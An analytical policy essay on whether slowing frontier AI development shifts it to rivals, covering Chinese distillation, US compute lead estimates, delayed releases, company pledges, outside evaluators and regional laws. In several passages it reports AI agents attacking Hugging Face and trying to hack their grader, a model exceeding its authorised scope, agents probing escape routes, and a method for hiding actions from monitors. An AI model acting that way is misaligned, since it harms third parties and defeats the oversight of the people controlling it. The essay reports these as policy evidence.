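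Distillation is also an ordinary technique. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it (CNAS, 2026). American companies object to rivals using it without permission, which breaches their terms of service. Chinese officials defended the practice when American officials complained in July. That month Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the launch compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. Bessent soon threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for covert, industrial-scale copying, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*.

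American companies have also made their models harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to spot extraction attempts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests a 90 to 99% cut in the data distillers collect, at a possible cost of 5 to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says testers who tried to recover its models' hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time before its changes and less than 1% afterwards.

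These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Coding is particularly hard to protect because the customer sees each action when a model edits files and runs tests on the customer's computer, and a follower can learn from those actions without seeing the reasoning behind them. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese developers have copied most in coding, where they are also closest to the Americans.

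### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Using the past relationship between computing power and capability, it estimated that this advantage alone would give the Americans a 13-month lead. It also estimated, from evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that copying shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap that Epoch observes.

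80,000 Hours also says that distillation helps Chinese firms as much as having four times as many chips would. This agrees with the other description. A sixteenfold increase in chips is four doublings and is worth 13 months, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months and a fourfold increase is worth 6.5 months.

Each step could be wrong. In its experiments, DeepSeek was copying its own model, so it had access to all of the model's output, including the kind of reasoning that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide in their own models. A small model's large improvement on a maths test may also be weak evidence about a large model already near the frontier.

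The ratio of 16 matters just as much. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%, a ratio of only 5.3. At 3.25 months per doubling, that ratio would produce a lead of about eight months, and copying would explain only about one month of the difference between that lead and the observed gap. Epoch's finding that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of leading computing power at the end of 2025 supports a ratio closer to IFP's. But the 6.5-month figure also depends on counting chips that China has good reason to hide.

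Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, which is close to IFP's result. ChinaTalk suspects that the full benefit of drafting is larger, because distillation is only part of it. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that American outputs give a new model a good start in reasoning, but strongly rejects the idea that they are the main cause of Chinese progress.

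### If American laboratories had less computing power

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown, one of which restricts what American developers can use, for example by limiting their computing power or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk concludes that with these restrictions the United States would lose a sizable part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

By a rough calculation from IFP's figures, halving American computing power would reduce the advantage from 16 times to eight, or from four doublings to three. That would shorten the lead from computing power alone by 3.25 months. How much of the lead remains after copying depends on how copying works.

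| American computing power | Lead from computing power alone | Lead if copying recovers half of it | Lead if copying is worth four times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | none |
| An eighth | 3.25 months | 1.6 months | none |

The third column assumes that followers gain less as the leader's lead shrinks, since there is less to copy. The last column assumes that the benefit stays the same until the follower catches up. Under either assumption, American laboratories could give up half their computing power and still be ahead, though by only three months in the last column.

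This calculation uses someone else's estimate and assumes that every doubling corresponds to the same number of months, that China's computing power relative to the old American level doesn't change, and that laboratories cut research and customer service equally. A company that protected its research by serving fewer customers would lose less progress. Each month here means a month of progress at the present pace.

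Unlike a single cut, a cap on growth would reduce the American lead gradually. If American laboratories kept their present computing power while China's doubled every year, the lead from computing power would shrink by 3.25 months each year. China would catch up in four years, or in two if copying helps it as much as having four times the chips. How long the United States could maintain a cap would depend mostly on how fast China got more chips, which is why Amodei wants to keep the export controls.

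Chips that American laboratories didn't buy would go to other buyers. Most would probably go to American companies, since Amazon says it can't meet its cloud customers' demand this year or next. But if some went to foreign data centres that rent to Chinese developers, a limit on American laboratories would cause displacement in the strict sense. The November 2026 rental rule would be the main protection against that.

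### If American laboratories released models later

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, laboratories keep building at full speed but hold each model back for longer while they test it. Chinese developers can't distil a model they can't use, so a six-month delay in release would also delay their distillation by six months. The delay would therefore not necessarily shorten the American lead by six months.

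Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January, keeps it to itself for two months, as ChinaTalk assumes, and releases it in March. A Chinese laboratory matches it seven months later, in October. ChinaTalk estimates that without drafting, the match would come 13 or 14 months after release, in April or May of the following year. The table shows the effect of extra delay if Chinese laboratories learned nothing from a model before its release.

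| Extra delay | Release | Chinese match | Time since the Americans finished the model | Time since its release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | March | October | 9 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | September | the next April | 15 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | the next March | the next April or May | 15–16 months | 1–2 months |

With six extra months of delay, customers would see the same seven-month lead as before, while the true lead would grow from nine months to 15. Another six months would add almost nothing to the true lead, because by then Chinese laboratories would have made the same advances without drafting. It would also nearly eliminate the lead that customers see. Delay therefore helps only up to about the amount of time that drafting saves Chinese laboratories. If drafting saves them one month instead of six or seven, even a short delay would mostly shrink American companies'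 public lead and add little to their true lead.

American companies would lose revenue during a slowdown, but Chinese ones wouldn't necessarily get it. When DeepSeek released V4, it admitted that it lacked the chips to serve the strongest version to most customers. A chip shortage limits open-weight models less, because American companies can run them on American hardware. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that V4 was at least four times cheaper than American competitors and that Chinese models already have more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face.

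In June 2026, the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching it off for everyone. The next day, the Chinese company Zhipu announced GLM 5.2 at less than a tenth of the price. The ban may well have helped Zhipu sell the model, but it can't explain the release, because development must have started earlier.

Delaying release also doesn't address one of Amodei's main worries, which is losing control of AI inside a laboratory. Laboratories would keep making their unreleased models more capable and could keep using them for research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to hack the system that graded their performance, and they didn't need a customer to do damage. Delaying release protects the public from misuse and may protect the American lead, but someone who shares Amodei's worry would also want limits on computing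 power or automated research. ChinaTalk thinks such limits could be combined with delayed release.

### Whether China could lead on its own

The strongest evidence that Chinese laboratories can innovate is their work on efficiency. Chan described two examples in testimony to Congress. DeepSeek developed Sparse Attention, which reduces the memory and computation a model needs to relate the parts of a long text to one another, and Zhipu has adopted it. Moonshot built a different design that handles inputs of up to a million tokens (pieces of words) at much lower cost. McGuire, who is generally sceptical about Chinese progress, thinks such work shows that Chinese laboratories are largely keeping pace with American ones in algorithmic efficiency.

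Chinese laboratories wouldn't overtake American ones just by keeping pace in efficiency, though. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for laboratories with few chips to compete: they can improve algorithms and data faster than rivals with more chips, copy those rivals' innovations, or train on their models' outputs. Only the first could take them past the frontier. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the laboratories with fewer chips more, and American laboratories can also use the innovations China publishes. Epoch's Anson Ho sees little reason to expect laboratories with fewer chips to find improvements faster, since they can run fewer experiments.

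Some Chinese executives have the same worry. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one report attributed the ban to fear of the White House, while another paraphrased Zhang as saying that distillation could close the gap but would hardly let ByteDance pull ahead. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that without more originality "China will forever be a follower." If ByteDance obeys the ban and its models still keep up with those of Chinese rivals that distill, that will be good evidence that IFP has overestimated how much distillation helps.

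Since the summer, Washington has restricted chip rentals and, at about the same time, American companies have strengthened their defences against copying, which provides another rough test of the dependence theory. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap between American and Chinese models may grow from between three and six months to as many as nine, and that Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. On one index of model quality, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, although a recent change in the index's methods had lowered Chinese scores slightly. The timing fits the theory, but because Chinese developers lost chips and training data together, nobody can tell how much of the slowdown comes from each.

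Cutting off American outputs could also push Chinese laboratories to become more original, much as chip controls gave Huawei captive customers. An American slowdown might do the same by leaving them less to follow. Either would still slow them down in the short run, because they would have to pay for research they now get cheaply. They would also have fewer American successes to learn from. When an American laboratory succeeds with an expensive method, every competitor learns that the method is worth trying. A source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek might be working on self-driving cars today if ChatGPT hadn't convinced Liang that language models were a good bet.

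mtslive's *America First* draws the optimistic conclusion that American laboratories could slow down together and keep their lead, if it is true that Chinese progress depends on theirs, but admits that this is speculative. The evidence supports a weaker version: Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat, and they would find it much harder to pass the American frontier than to reach it.

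### If AI speeds up AI research

A lead of a few months might matter much more once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Suppose a model makes its owner's research three times as fast, and the leader builds it seven months before the follower. By the time the follower has an equally good model, the leader has made 21 months of progress at the old pace. If the leader instead pauses for ten months as soon as it has the model, the follower catches up after seven months. The three extra months of pause then put the leader behind by nine months of progress at the old pace.

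This objection is better than the general claim that every month counts, because it explains why some months would count more than others. McGuire thought in April that the American lead might be growing because American companies were using AI to speed up their own research. One of the restrictions ChinaTalk considers is a rule against automating research, which resembles Amodei's speed limit. Under such a rule, American companies would lose that advantage, a loss that the calculation about computing power left out.

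But the example exaggerates the follower's speed. Automated researchers need chips to run on, and more chips to test their ideas. A Chinese laboratory with a sixteenth of the computing power could run far fewer of them, so its research would be slower even if its model were equally good. Computing power might matter more in this period than it does now, and if it did, so would the controls on China's supply. ChinaTalk's finding about coding is more worrying, because AI research is mostly software work and Chinese models are closest to American ones in coding.

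### Theft, and a jump after the pause

Chinese spies might steal a model's weights whether or not American laboratories slow down. Theft changes little if the slowdown limits how capable American models become, because the more capable models won't exist to be stolen. Theft is a much bigger problem when laboratories build models but delay releasing them. A laboratory that holds a model for eight months has to guard it throughout, and one theft during that time would give the thief everything the delay was meant to withhold. Longer delays therefore make sense only for laboratories with very good security.

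Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that chips and ideas would accumulate during a pause, so developers could suddenly train much more capable models when it ended. If a government banned larger training runs for two years while American laboratories doubled their chips each year, the first run afterwards could use four times as much computing power. If each doubling normally takes 3.25 months, that would bring 6.5 months of progress at once, and two years of new ideas would add to it. AI would be no more capable than without the pause, but safety researchers would have had no chance to study the models in between, which are the most likely to show how the next ones will go wrong.

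A government could avoid most of the jump by raising the limit in steps. It could also limit how many chips laboratories own, not just the size of their training runs, so that they stockpile fewer. Companies that expected a long ban would probably buy fewer chips anyway. This objection applies less to Amodei's plan than to the 2023 letter, because models would keep improving under a speed limit and researchers could study each one.

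A jump in AI progress after a pause would favour the United States over China, because American laboratories would have accumulated far more chips and could quickly regain lost ground. That advantage also makes the jump more dangerous, because both sides would know that the first few months after the pause could decide who led.

### Using up the lead at the right time

If a lead is valuable mainly because it gives time for safety work, the best time to use it may be just before systems become dangerous. A pause much earlier would leave researchers with only weaker models to study, which was Amodei's objection to pausing in 2023. During a later pause, Chinese laboratories could reach the American frontier by copying, but they would need their own discoveries to pass it. With a true lead of nine months, the United States could pause for six months and still be ahead when it resumed, even if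 China didn't slow down at all.

Safety research is probably most useful when AI research is speeding up most, so each month of pause would then use up more of the lead than it would have a year earlier. Laboratories would also have to judge when to pause. If they waited for unmistakable evidence of danger, they might already have built the system they were worried about, and if they paused too early, they would have used up the lead by the time they needed it.

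Anyone planning a pause would also need to know the size of the US lead, when neither country would want to reveal its best models. A seven-month pause, matching Epoch's average gap, would leave the two countries level in public models, and any remaining US lead would be in unreleased ones. If the gap were only four months, Epoch's minimum, China would end up three months ahead.

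## Developers that held back alone

A company that slows down alone competes with others under the same laws, some of them only weeks behind it and eager for its customers. Several AI developers have held something back anyway, but it is hard to tell whether this changed what their rivals did.

### Google and Anthropic in 2022

Daniel De Freitas, Noam Shazeer and their colleagues at Google built a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google presented it as LaMDA in 2021 but wouldn't let the public use it. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How Google Became Cautious of AI and Gave Microsoft an Opening* (2023), executives told De Freitas and Shazeer at least once that their program fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022.

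That was displacement in the strict sense, on a small scale, because Google had stopped the work and the researchers took it to a company that would release it. OpenAI, by contrast, had been selling access to its language models since 2020 and would surely have kept releasing them whatever Google did, but it moved faster because it expected competition. Hao and Warzel reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023) that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic led OpenAI's leaders to put out ChatGPT quickly instead of waiting for GPT-4.

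Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but held it back, using it for safety research. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Its restraint therefore delayed the first hugely popular chatbot by some months at most, and rumours about the unreleased Claude helped prompt that chatbot's release. OpenAI didn't know Anthropic had decided to hold Claude back, so the decision could hardly have reassured it.

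Google reversed course within months of ChatGPT's launch and opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. The race intensified because a rival had succeeded, not because Google had held back. If Google had released LaMDA in 2021, the race might have intensified more than a year earlier. Google also withheld only a product. It kept publishing research that rivals used, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT runs.

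### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of AI capability to the safeguards they would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic withheld no model in this episode, but the change matters because a company known for caution accepted the claim that restraint shifts development to less careful developers, and changed its own rules accordingly.

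Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) considers what would happen if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. It predicts that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen", though Anthropic thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic kept the passage almost unchanged in a later version. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

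So the policy rests on a forecast that was worse than Anthropic's experience up to then. In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said it had been able to introduce its stricter ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. These safeguards, in place since May 2025, were aimed mainly at people with modest resources who might use Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic expected later safeguards to be much harder. For example, the research organisation RAND judged in a report that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from national security agencies. A company that had promised to pause until it met such a standard might never have resumed. Anthropic could have kept the promise by writing easier standards, but it said this would have defeated the purpose.

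Anthropic still promises to delay under some conditions. It will do so if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Its working definition of such a model is one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is managing the risk well and that Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker.

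That leaves out probably the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. If Anthropic were three months ahead and needed five months of safety work, the new policy would let it resume with the work unfinished. If other companies copied the rule, two developers could each be willing to wait for the other, yet both would carry on because neither had strong evidence about the other's safeguards. Han and colleagues' model has a similar problem, but in that model developers always gain by being careless, whereas these companies would lack only information, which outside inspectors could provide.

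In June, Anthropic proposed a coordinated pause on the condition that "multiple well-resourced labs" in several countries agree to stop on the same terms, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's view that month was that no one lab, company or special interest group should be left to decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but within weeks OpenAI had to slow down alone.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

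OpenAI began holding work back after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the measures it took that summer, and its later post *Path to Astra* gives the date its largest training run went ahead. A second incident in September led to another pause. Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' account of that report, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

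| What OpenAI held back | For how long | What continued or followed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet | From just after the July attack, with no single end date | Work resumed case by case under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on August 18 | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
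| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until August 28 | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Training of the most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 | Training without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released as planned | GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November |

OpenAI said the new security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. But customers saw little effect. On September 3, 16 days after announcing the first pause, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it claimed surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). According to Fortune, the pause had covered only some aspects of training from the start.

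Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1 (9to5Mac) and Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 (Reuters), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 (9to5Google). Such models take months to train and test, so the companies must have started all three before they could have known about OpenAI's pauses. A rival might still have moved a launch forward by a week or two to take advantage, but no evidence of that has emerged. Anthropic also said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks that August, after incidents of its own.

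Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed OpenAI longer than either training pause, but the company had other models to sell. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that OpenAI upgraded its cheaper model, Sol, to version 6.1 a few weeks after Astra's September launch. In November it released version 6.2 of both. On one test of long tasks, the new Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5% at a twentieth of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The new Astra was also the first public model that OpenAI rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters, but that doesn't establish that the new model was free of the old one's tendency to exceed its instructions.

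During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They found flaws in almost every service that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. When training resumed on October 1, OpenAI cut its frontier models off from the internet until it had better safeguards. OpenAI said the agents had found no route out that was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Even this short pause led to repairs that should reduce risk, a benefit to weigh against any displacement of development to less careful developers.

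But OpenAI didn't announce that it had resumed training until October 23, so a competitor that had slowed down in response would have kept waiting for three weeks after OpenAI restarted. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that a pilot review earlier in the year by the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

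The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. That is long enough to fix security flaws, but probably too short for investors to move their money or for researchers to change jobs. OpenAI's experience is therefore consistent with displacement that takes a year to appear.

### Who is left when caution is voluntary

Karnofsky's worry in *We're Not Ready* applies to that longer period. He feared that an "honor system" would drive out the people most concerned about AI, leading to less progress on protective measures relative to progress on capabilities.

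Suppose 80 people in a field work on making AI more capable and 20 on making it safe. If 10 capability researchers and 15 safety researchers quit for reasons of conscience, capability work falls by an eighth and safety work by three-quarters, leaving 14 capability researchers for each safety researcher instead of four. The field moves a little more slowly but is much less prepared for the systems it builds.

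This argument is persuasive about people who quit, but a company can pause without dismissing its safety staff. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved projects into its more secure systems, and Anthropic kept studying Claude while withholding it in 2022. Both could give up some speed or sales, at least for a time, without giving up safety research. Anthropic would reply that this can't last, because a company without a frontier model can't study one, and without customers it can't pay for the next model.

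The people who left Google because of its caution were the ones who wanted to release the chatbot, a pattern Karnofsky didn't discuss. A cautious company may keep its cautious employees and lose the impatient ones to start-ups, where nobody is likely to restrain them. This could be as bad for the whole field as the scenario Karnofsky described, even though the worried people stay in AI.

Karnofsky still favoured voluntary commitments like Anthropic's, under which a developer would pause only if its models reached certain capabilities without adequate safeguards, because people who disagreed about the danger could all support them. He also thought regulation would be necessary and should eventually be stricter than the limits companies set for themselves. Anthropic withdrew its pledge in 2026, which supports his case for regulation, since a company can cancel a voluntary promise just when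 keeping it becomes expensive.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks caution can also spread through competition, in what he calls a "race to the top". As he described it in his November essay, Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and when candidates join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

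The best evidence is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and GovAI counts 11 companies that followed it. The frameworks then became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If Anthropic had stayed out of the industry to avoid speeding it up, some of this might have happened later or not at all.

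However, imitation wasn't the only pressure on these companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. Publishing a framework also costs much less than delaying a model. Competitors copied the document, but it is much less clear that they would have copied a long and expensive pause. Anthropic removed its own commitment to pause before this could be tested.

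Amodei concedes that although a leading company has more influence over its competitors' practices, "being ahead also accelerates the field." Whether Anthropic's presence lowers the total risk depends on which effect is larger. Suppose its example makes every unit of AI work 25% less dangerous. Total risk then falls by 10% if competition from Anthropic causes 20% more work, but rises by 5% if it causes 40% more. The two effects balance at 33%. Nobody has measured either effect, so Amodei's statement that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy" is a judgement, and he has an obvious interest in it.

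Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, thinks Anthropic is making a bad trade-off by racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, drawing other companies into both races. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks spreading them to the whole industry wouldn't justify the extra speed. He also points to Amodei's admission that the race to the top works to some extent even for a company that is behind. If Anthropic could keep much of its influence from second place, it would have less reason to push for first. A smaller concern is that job candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give its competitors a false idea of what attracts staff.

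### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In a September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic, whatever others did, to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to match this. The exchange was a quick test of the race to the top, on a measure where it should work if it works anywhere, because the measure costs relatively little and doesn't require anyone to stop training.

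The speed of OpenAI's response is some evidence for Amodei's theory, though OpenAI may have wanted evaluators anyway. METR had already published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August, and OpenAI had strong reasons to show that it was dealing with the problem. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz calls the original commitment excellent, but says the companies have stopped short of giving evaluators full employee-like access because they have trade secrets to protect. Rivals seem to have matched each other in making the promise and later in being reluctant to carry it out in full.

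Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators can restrain a company without government backing. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the employees beside them do, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the AI companies' investors pay them well, the evaluators will depend on the people they are meant to check. He compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

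METR and Redwood's October report on OpenAI partly answers Karpf, since it included findings that embarrassed the company. But it also supports Karpf, because METR and Redwood could only report OpenAI's claim that it had fixed the problems. Evaluators with access to several companies could still supply the evidence that Anthropic's conditional promises require. They could tell each company whether its rivals were really holding back, if their contracts allowed it.

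On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. Amodei describes it as advocating steps similar to his across the industry. Companies that hadn't made Anthropic's commitment signed the accord only 17 days after his essay. But the president's involvement makes it hard to attribute their signing to hiring or imitation, and Trump had reasons to prefer a voluntary accord to the regulation he opposed. The accord has no legal force, and its reported terms don't limit how fast companies may build. It may therefore spread some forms of care without showing whether anyone would join a costly pause.

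### Lost customers and additional danger

Executives who warn against slowing down alone often confuse their company's loss of business with harm to everyone. The company loses business when customers go to a competitor. Everyone is worse off if the competitor uses those customers' money to do dangerous work it couldn't otherwise have done. A company can lose a lot of business while causing very little of this wider harm.

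Suppose a developer cancels $1 billion of training, and customers who would have paid it $400 million switch to a rival. If the rival spends a quarter of that, $100 million, on extra training, the leakage rate is 10%. The pause would then backfire in this way only if the rival's work were more than ten times as dangerous per dollar. If the customers never returned, the rival could add $100 million every year and replace the full $1 billion in ten years. But the first developer would have less to spend each year, so much of the money would only have moved from one training budget to another, and it would matter more which rival gained the customers than how much it earned from them.

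Lost customers may also return. Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot in 2022, and by September 2026 Karpf thought it was winning the commercial race. Google was late too, but still had the money and staff to compete at the frontier. Smaller developers might not survive a similar delay, and their decisions are the least likely to be documented.

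## Regional AI laws and the threat to move

Unlike voluntary restraint, a law also binds the competitors who would otherwise take a cautious company's customers. But a company that dislikes a regional law can threaten to leave the region, as OpenAI did in 2023. How seriously to take such a threat depends mostly on whether the law applies where the company develops its models or where it sells them.

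### What a law attaches to

A developer can avoid a law tied to the place of development by developing elsewhere. British copyright law, for example, covers AI training only if the copying happens in Britain. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the London company Stability AI for training an image generator on its pictures. In 2025, Getty dropped that part of the case because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. There is no sign that Stability AI trained abroad to avoid the law, but another company could do so. OpenAI told the British government that year that companies choose where to train partly by how easy it is to comply with the rules, as Abiri notes.

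The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. Suppose a developer makes a profit of €2 billion a year in the EU before paying €200 million a year to comply with the law. If the law applied only to development in Europe, the developer could move its laboratory, save the €200 million and keep its European customers. Under the Act, moving the laboratory saves nothing unless the developer also leaves the European market, and leaving would make sense only if compliance cost more than €2 billion a year.

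Ignoring the law is risky too. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's market access and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For a developer with €40 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU AI Act may also cover models that a company never releases publicly.

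The American state laws are also hard to escape by moving a laboratory.

| Law | Who has to comply | What escaping it would take |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that put a model on the EU market | Giving up European customers |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with no condition that they train in California | Probably cutting all business ties with California |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Developers whose frontier models are developed, deployed or operating in New York, even in part | Having neither a laboratory nor users in New York |
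| Illinois's law on AI in hiring | Employers in Illinois | Moving the employer, since the developer's location is irrelevant |

A law that applies to sales in a region also binds foreign rivals that want customers there. In late August, the Commission asked more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, about their safety and security measures, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). That partly answers OpenAI's complaint that regional laws slow American companies while barely affecting Chinese ones. But such a law has little effect on developers with no customers in the region, such as a military project or a Chinese company that sells only in China.

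### Predictions that companies would leave

In May 2023, while the EU was still drafting its AI Act, Altman said OpenAI would try to comply but would pull out of Europe if it couldn't. He reversed himself within days, and DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reports that he had "no plans to leave." The Decoder's *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says Sam Altman* (2023) suggests that OpenAI had never intended to give up a market of more than 500 million customers to Google. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said that if OpenAI couldn't meet basic requirements, its systems "aren't fit for the European market", Daily Sabah reported.

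OpenAI has since opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps developers show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, but the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign.

In California, the main fight was over SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned in a letter that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote it, replied that leaving wouldn't help, because the bill covered any company doing business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so nobody can check Kwon's prediction. In his veto message,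 he mainly objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which is mostly about transparency. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in San Francisco. This is weak evidence against Kwon's claim, since SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have. Elon Musk did announce in July 2024 that he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX from California to Texas, but he blamed a law about transgender pupils, and the next month he supported SB 1047.

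Supporters of a ten-year bar on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025, warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the bar. American developers were still ahead more than a year later, but few state laws had begun to apply to them. New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The warning was also about the United States losing its lead, not about development moving elsewhere.

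No frontier developer has publicly moved its headquarters or training out of California or the EU because of an AI law. Most never trained models in the EU, so they had little there to move.

### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have delayed products in Europe much more often than they have left. Google opened Bard to American and British users in March 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns. Anthropic opened Claude's website to Americans and Britons in July 2023 and to EU residents ten months later. In September 2024, Meta released versions of its Llama model that could process images, under a licence that excluded companies based in the EU, which it had blamed on the unpredictability of European regulation.

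Privacy law probably explains more of these delays than the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) supports this explanation. In each case, the developer built the model anyway and Europeans waited for it. The delays disadvantaged Europeans, but they are poor evidence that European law pushed development somewhere less careful.

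### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. The authority lifted the ban about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. OpenAI returned to the Italian market without moving any of its operations.

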